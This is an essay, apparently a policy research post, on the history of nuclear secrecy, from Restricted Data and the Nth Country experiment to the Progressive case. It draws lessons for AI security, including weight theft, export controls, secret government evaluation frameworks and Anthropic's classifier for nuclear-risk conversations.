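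Congress had meanwhile chosen secrecy in the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946. The act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication was safe. Unlike ordinary secrets, which an official must classify, Restricted Data is "born secret", or secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen comes up with it. The Federation of American Scientists calls this policy constitutionally questionable and says the government last used it to classify privately generated information in 2001.

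### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, tried to find out how much protection the remaining secrets gave. It asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb for an imaginary "Nth country" using only public sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. They could request unclassified technical help and use the laboratory's computers, but could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that the supervisors' reactions would not reveal that they were on the right track. They also needed security clearances, because their own ideas would be Restricted Data as soon as they had them.

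A uranium bomb would have been quicker to design, but they chose plutonium implosion, partly because it was a more interesting problem. They finished the design in late 1966, after about three person-years of work, and submitted it to a hypothetical test the following April. According to the National Security Archive (2025), Dobson remembered the senior weapons designer James Frank telling them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima explosion.

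Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the design was proven to work. Two reviewers at Livermore checked it with computer programs that the young physicists didn't have and got different results. They thought the pair's confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted. The rest of their critique is mostly blacked out. Wellerstein guesses that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most, compared with about 13 at Hiroshima.

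Other documents add a little support to the official claim of success. A State Department memorandum by Fulton, in *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, reports that three physicists working part-time had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". Frank also told government audiences that the study had succeeded. Neither man gave a yield, and Fulton was repeating what he had heard at a briefing. A bomb built to the design would probably have exploded, but outsiders can't tell how well.

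The experiment has other limits as a test of secrecy. Frank put the three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the Los Alamos scientists hadn't known. They also built nothing, and their three person-years of design work were small compared with the effort needed to produce plutonium. The experiment's own estimates assumed a reactor and processing plants for 50 kilograms of plutonium, which would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff.

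### Centrifuges and the H-bomb

The need for fissile material was a strong barrier as long as producing it took enormous plants. Gas centrifuges make it much easier to enrich uranium. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre richer in uranium-235. American, British and Soviet scientists all tried centrifuges during the war and gave up. Small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States later made them work with fairly minor innovations, and they became about 50 times as efficient as other methods.

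Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, had developed the new centrifuge design as a prisoner in the Soviet Union. After his release he reproduced it at the University of Virginia and wrote an unclassified report on it there. In 1960 the US government classified further American centrifuge work and persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to do the same. By then the basic design was public, and Zippe knew the rest. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who had worked for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its bomb programme.

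Classification probably still had some effect. Zippe's report described a laboratory machine, and a working plant needs thousands of centrifuges that run reliably for years. Khan wanted the classified Dutch designs and a list of suppliers because the public literature wasn't enough. There is no good estimate of how many years classification delayed other countries.

In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked out how a hydrogen bomb could use a fission bomb to compress and ignite fusion fuel. The US government never officially disclosed the details. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland describing what he had inferred about the method from interviews and public sources. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data, and in March a federal judge barred its publication.

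MacKenzie thinks the lawsuit backfired, since it drew attention to Morland's guesses and in effect confirmed some of them. Collecting information on the H-bomb became a cause for civil libertarians. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed similar material, and the article appeared in November. No higher court ever ruled on whether the government can suppress secrets that private citizens work out for themselves.

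The ban therefore delayed *The Progressive*'s article by more than half a year. The secret had stayed hidden from the public for 28 years, but secrecy was much less effective against governments with weapons laboratories. By 1968 the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs.

### What documents cannot convey

Nuclear weapons may have spread slowly partly because nobody can write down everything needed to build one. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* explains a distinction made by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh. Explicit knowledge can be recorded in words or symbols, while tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, hasn't been written down and perhaps can't be. Tacit knowledge passes between people who work together, and it can disappear when they retire. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic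 bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that the world could therefore partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

The wartime physicists underestimated the practical work. Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once the plutonium was available. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000.

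Countries that tried to copy the American bomb found it hard too. Soviet scientists had Fuchs's diagram but still took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, said they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Britain had people who had been at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode. The British explosive charges shrank unevenly in the moulds, so the team filled the gaps with PVC tape. They twice changed the design they had meant to copy, and the work took five years.

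These durations are weaker evidence than they look. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, and the date of its test depended largely on when the plutonium was ready. British government departments were slow to release skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that the first tests by other countries all seem to have succeeded, which would be odd if the missing know-how were very hard to recreate. They add that people can learn some of the same skills by working on civilian reactors and conventional weapons, and that a crude bomb might be quicker to build.

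Khariton's remark and the estimate that spying saved one to two years could both be true if Soviet scientists mainly learned from the stolen documents which approach to pursue, and still had to do the work of making it succeed. The Nth Country physicists made substantial progress without stolen documents, but only on paper. The need to acquire tacit knowledge probably delays every new bomb programme by months or years, but is unlikely to stop a determined one.

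### What secrecy delayed, and what scarce material did

The table shows when the first five nuclear powers tested their weapons, using Ord's dates.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 or 1955 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |

(Most of the energy in the Soviet test of 1953 came from fission. The first true Soviet fusion bomb followed in 1955.)

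Much of the delay came because governments hadn't yet decided to build a bomb or couldn't afford one, so these gaps don't measure how long a secret lasted. France tested its first bomb 15 years after the United States, but it set up its weapons programme only in 1955 and needed about five years, the same as Britain. China also started in about 1955 and needed nine years.

The best estimate of how long secrecy about methods delayed the Soviet Union is still the one to two years that its spies saved it. Access to uranium mattered about as much. Igor Kurchatov, who directed the Soviet programme, said that uranium captured in Germany brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, which especially hampered the Soviet programme. That advantage couldn't last, because low-grade ore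 is common.

The Manhattan Project's budget shows that building the production plants was a much larger barrier than doing the research. Los Alamos and all other research and development accounted for 8% of the money, while the plants at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, where the project made its plutonium, took 80%. A spy could pass the research results to another country, but that country still had to pay for its own plants.

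Large plants are also hard to hide and need equipment that suppliers can refuse to sell, so other governments have a chance to notice and interfere. The National Security Archive still considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Hymans (2012), at least half of the nuclear weapons projects launched since 1970 have definitively failed, despite the spread of hardware and knowledge. He attributes this largely to mismanagement by rulers in developing countries, who undermined the professionalism of their own scientists and engineers.

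## Which nuclear lessons carry over to AI

Jet engines, microwave ovens and computers date from the same decade as the atomic bomb and have spread throughout the world, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that the bomb stayed rare even though knowledge of how to build one soon leaked. If AI resembles the bomb in this respect, governments could keep the most dangerous systems rare even after the methods leak. American security officials increasingly make the comparison. In June 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, likened the most powerful models to digital nuclear weapons, according to Antipov's *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе* (2026).

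### Chips in place of uranium

A competitor who learns a new training method still needs a huge number of advanced chips, and the electricity to run them, to build a frontier model. The need for chips therefore partly restricts who can build one, much as the need for fissile material restricted who could build a nuclear weapon. This makes secrecy less important, because a leaked method mainly helps people who already have the hardware.

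Chips are a weaker barrier than fissile material. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and physics limits how far a better design can reduce that amount. The computing power needed for a given level of AI performance, by contrast, keeps falling. If it goes on halving every eight months, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 12,500 in two years. Chips are also ordinary commercial goods, which makes them easier to smuggle. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped provide restricted chips to China. Members of Congress want stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill.

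Better methods can also replace chips, much as better centrifuges replaced enormous enrichment plants. Secrecy about methods is therefore probably worth more in AI than it was for most nuclear research after 1945, when production plants were the main obstacle.

### Know-how and stolen copies

AI secrets are harder to keep than nuclear secrets because less of the work depends on skills that documents can't convey. Nuclear engineers had to learn many such skills, including how to cast plutonium. AI researchers have tacit knowledge too, for instance about when a large training run is going wrong, but much more of their work is in code, which a computer can follow exactly, and AI assistants can supply some of the missing know-how.

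Rivals can also hire the people who have the rest of the know-how. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that he heard from friends that the Chinese company ByteDance had emailed basically everyone on the paper about Google's Gemini model to offer them senior jobs.

The largest difference is that stolen weights can be used immediately. Soviet scientists had a diagram of the American bomb and still took four years to build their own. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model as soon as they have suitable chips, and needs far fewer of them than training required. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison understates the problem, because a thief can copy weights as often as they like. The owner may also not notice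 the theft, since the original file stays on the server, whereas missing plutonium shows up in an inventory.

Model weights lose value as the field advances, and Aschenbrenner thought stealing GPT-4 would not have helped China much without the method behind it. He worried more about the theft of a model that can do AI research on its own, since a country far behind could use it to catch up. Weights are therefore better treated like fissile material than like blueprints, kept at a few guarded sites with strict limits on who can move them.

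### Companies, customers and visibility

Only five countries had tested a nuclear weapon by the end of 1964, and governments ran all the programmes. Several private companies in the United States and China now build very capable AI models, so more people can discover or leak the same secret. Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with basically no background checks. Private companies can still keep secrets. He points to trading firms such as Jane Street, which do so even though an employee could destroy the firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour. Unlike AI companies, however, trading firms don't have to show customers what they have discovered.

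AI companies have civilian customers around the world. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in its customer service, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Civilian demand funds better models, gives competitors outputs to copy and makes it expensive for a government to restrict access to a model. Nuclear secrecy came under similar pressure on a smaller scale. In 1954 Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act so that private companies could build power reactors, which meant giving them access to some Restricted Data.

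In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take control anyway, because states have repeatedly absorbed technologies that threatened their monopoly on violence. He thinks they will do so mostly through hurried decisions that they only partly reverse, and he wants security measures that spread some of the power instead of concentrating all of it.

A successful AI training run is easier to keep secret than a nuclear test. In 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet bomb test, so the United States knew within weeks that its monopoly had ended. A training run leaves no such trace, which helps a lab hide its progress but also makes any agreement to limit that progress harder to verify.

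### Could a voluntary pact work?

One hopeful lesson from 1940 is that scientists can keep a secret voluntarily once most of the leading ones agree. A simple model supports part of this. Suppose ten equally good groups are looking for the same result, and each would need 20 months on average if it worked alone. If their chances are independent and constant, the first group finds it after two months on average. If five groups promise not to publish, the result comes out after about four months. If nine promise, it takes 20 months, so the last few groups to promise add most of the delay.

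A lone outsider to a secrecy pact has the most to gain by staying out, since it would get all the credit. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris was such an outsider in 1939, when other physicists tried to keep fission research secret. AI has no equivalent of the committee that later held back physics papers while protecting their authors' priority. A pact among a few American labs might still delay a discovery that needs an enormous training run, but it would do little to delay an idea that a university group could test on a small model.

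### Aschenbrenner's case for government protection

Aschenbrenner draws a different lesson from the same history. In his telling, secrecy came "just in time" to keep Fermi's graphite measurement from Germany. He argues that the US government should help protect AI secrets before a similar discovery leaks. (He presents the graphite secret as decisive, which is more than the historical evidence supports.)

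His main concern in 2024 was algorithmic secrets, the technical advances that let a lab train better models. He estimated that these advances roughly triple computing efficiency each year. Over three years that would multiply the value of a cluster of chips by about 30, so he thought that losing the secrets could undo the effect of restricting chip exports. He thought they needed protection before model weights did, because labs were already developing them and the weights would become critical only later.

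He wanted labs to start with ordinary precautions and then, with government help, move to much stricter ones:

- Data centres with no outside network connection and security like that of a military base, including those that only run models.
- Rooms built for handling classified information, where all research staff would work.
- Intensive vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to change jobs.
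- Approval by several people before anyone runs code.

A security expert told him that even after a crash programme by private companies, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. He answered the objection that all this would slow American labs by saying that 90% of the speed with a lead is better than full speed with none. He also thought a lead of one or two years would leave time to make the systems safe, while one or two months would not.

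His argument is weakest where it assumes that rivals catch up mainly through leaks. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and predicted that they would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. By the middle of 2026, Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. The public evidence doesn't show whether the secrets leaked as he predicted or Chinese researchers found similar methods themselves, which security measures can't prevent. His measures also make mistakes harder to find, because researchers can't correct work they can't see. His case is much stronger for model weights, which nobody can work out by reasoning, than for methods.

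### Whom the secrecy shut out

In his AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo argues against a secret AI project by citing the Manhattan Project, which he says was kept secret from Congress, partly because its leaders feared losing their funding, but not from the Soviet Union. This is nearly right, though a handful of congressional leaders learned about the bomb in 1944 so that they could get the money approved. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating military spending, agreed not to ask about the project and received a full briefing only after he became president, when Stalin already knew about it.

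The Manhattan Project kept its secret from America's wartime enemies, Germany and Japan. Such secrecy can delay a rival, but it can also prevent oversight at home.

The harm that nuclear secrecy did to American decisions is well documented. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe how General Groves used secrecy to win arguments. He forecast a 20-year American nuclear monopoly, partly because of a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. He wouldn't discuss that effort, so critics couldn't challenge his reasoning. Bush, Conant and Szilard thought the Soviet Union could find enough good ore, but secrecy rules stifled their objections. In early 1946, Truman believed the monopoly would last a long time because Groves did.

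Military planners were also misinformed. A January 1946 plan listed 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed the use of 98 bombs, with another 98 in reserve, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff formally complained that Groves was keeping intelligence from them. Secrecy had left the government's own experts unable to do their jobs, a different failure from leaving the public uninformed. An AI company could repeat this failure by withholding information about a model's abilities from the staff who write its safety case.

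The US government's current handling of AI raises similar concerns. In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for testing new models. Developers give the government access up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). By early August the White House said the framework was finished but wouldn't disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

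A lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records, described in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), but they revealed very little. Meanwhile, the small Commerce Department centre that tests AI models had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026).

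Semafor's column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the government has little to hide yet, because nobody can certify a model as safe. In the columnist's view, the framework mainly gives officials early notice of abilities that matter for cyberattacks and defences, which they would want to keep private anyway. This is a reasonable defence of hiding test results and methods, but it doesn't justify hiding the rules about who must submit a model. De Mooy notes that the government published the key lengths that triggered export controls on encryption while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish a capability threshold for AI and keep its test methods secret.

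Another proposal, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The federal government would then see more of the research that matters most in the endgame. But if only the executive branch saw the disclosures, Congress could know about as little of this research as it knew of the Manhattan Project in 1944.

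### Control requires disclosure

The Baruch Plan suggests a third lesson, that countries can't jointly control a technology while hiding it from each other. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, but they found that excessive secrecy was only part of the problem. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where the Soviet facilities were and therefore what to bomb. They doubt that any monitoring scheme could have given the Americans enough information without looking like a threat to the Soviet Union's existence.

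The order of the steps made this worse, because the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only "two cards": American ignorance of its scientific progress and its uranium. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to disclose information about both before the United States had committed itself. The Americans had secrets to protect too, including how few bombs they had.

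Zaidi and Dafoe don't think more openness would have saved the Baruch Plan, because Stalin was already determined to build a bomb and many American supporters of international control were lukewarm. They also mention cases where secrecy helped cooperation, such as President Nixon's approach to China, which the public might have punished leaders for if it had been known and failed. Diplomats may therefore need to negotiate in private even when the aim is an agreement to disclose.

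The practical lesson for AI is that both sides should reveal only what an agreement needs, and do so at the same time. An inspector might confirm that a data centre isn't running a training job above an agreed size without reading its code or learning how to break in. Reliable tools for this don't exist yet. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the US government speed up their development so that countries that distrust each other can make agreements. This seems worthwhile even if such an agreement is unlikely soon, because nobody can invent the tools in the middle of a crisis.

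### What a "born secret" rule for AI would cover

A law modelled on Restricted Data would have to define which AI research was "born secret", which would be very difficult. A nuclear weapon is a specific device, but the method that trains a dangerous AI model may also train one that finds tumours. A rule based on computing power would miss ideas that researchers test in small models, and its threshold would go out of date as methods improved. A rule based on danger would require people to know what an idea could do before trying it.

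As of early December 2026, the US government doesn't appear to have classified AI research itself. Its ordinary classification rules would make that difficult, because they apply only to information that the government owns, controls or commissions. They generally don't cover a lab's privately funded research.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can order a private inventor to keep a patent application secret if a defence agency thinks publishing it would harm national security. An inventor who disobeys can be imprisoned for up to two years, though inventors can claim compensation for their losses. In 1978 the government imposed such an order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew it within months, after protests. The act is nearly useless for controlling AI training methods, since a lab that wants to keep a method secret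 doesn't apply for a patent.

Export controls are a more powerful tool. They can stop a company from sending technology abroad, and showing it to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. But they generally don't cover published information, so they restrict selective sharing much more than open publication.

In January 2025 the Biden administration extended these controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations and exempted weights that anyone could download. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, which it said would burden companies and harm relations with other countries. The rule would have restricted files rather than ideas, so it was easier to define than a "born secret" category.

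A year later, the Trump administration used export controls against specific models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly ordered Anthropic to cut off non-US citizens from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* points out that Anthropic couldn't block only non-citizens, partly because many of the people working on the models were foreign nationals. Both models went offline. Fable returned after 19 days, while Mythos stayed restricted to approved partners. A "born secret" rule would cause the same problem in every lab that employs foreign researchers. Other countries could respond with controls of their own, and China's commerce ministry has already talked with technology companies about banning exports of the country's best models.

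Secrecy rules for AI research would face a constitutional objection in the United States, where courts very rarely let the government ban speech in advance. The Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, and the *Progressive* case left the question open for nuclear secrets. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that requiring a licence to export encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. A paper explaining a training method would have a strong claim to protection, though it is much less clear whether a file of weights counts as speech. A vague rule would also leave researchers unable to tell which ideas were illegal to share.

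Controls on model weights are easier to justify, both legally and practically, than secrecy about ideas. A company can identify and guard weights, and controlling them leaves people free to discuss how AI works.

### Testing for knowledge a lab may not hold

The original "born secret" rule already creates a problem for AI companies. A lab needs to know whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but its staff can't lawfully see the classified information they would need to judge the model's answers. In April 2024 Anthropic began working on this with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons.

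Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the company and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) divided the work. For a year, NNSA staff tried to get dangerous information out of Claude models in a secure environment. They then listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations. It tested the classifier on invented conversations (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), and the NNSA checked whether the labels were right. The agency did not have to reveal its secrets or see Anthropic's users' chats.

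The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous examples and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test conversations were dangerous, a far higher share than in real use. The test included only about 80 harmless examples, so the absence of false alarms is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. Even at a rate of 1%, if one nuclear conversation in 10,000 were dangerous, the classifier would raise about a hundred false alarms for each real case it caught.

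The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of Claude's traffic. It flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second tool identified as harmless by analysing several flagged conversations together. It also caught test prompts from Anthropic employees who didn't know it was running. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it can be hard to tell a legitimate researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb.

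Outsiders can't check whether the NNSA's list is complete, so they have to trust the agency about what the classifier misses. The same division of work could still be useful for biological weapons, where a government laboratory could write similar lists. It would be harder to apply to AI research secrets, because AI labs hold those themselves and would first have to trust an outsider with them.
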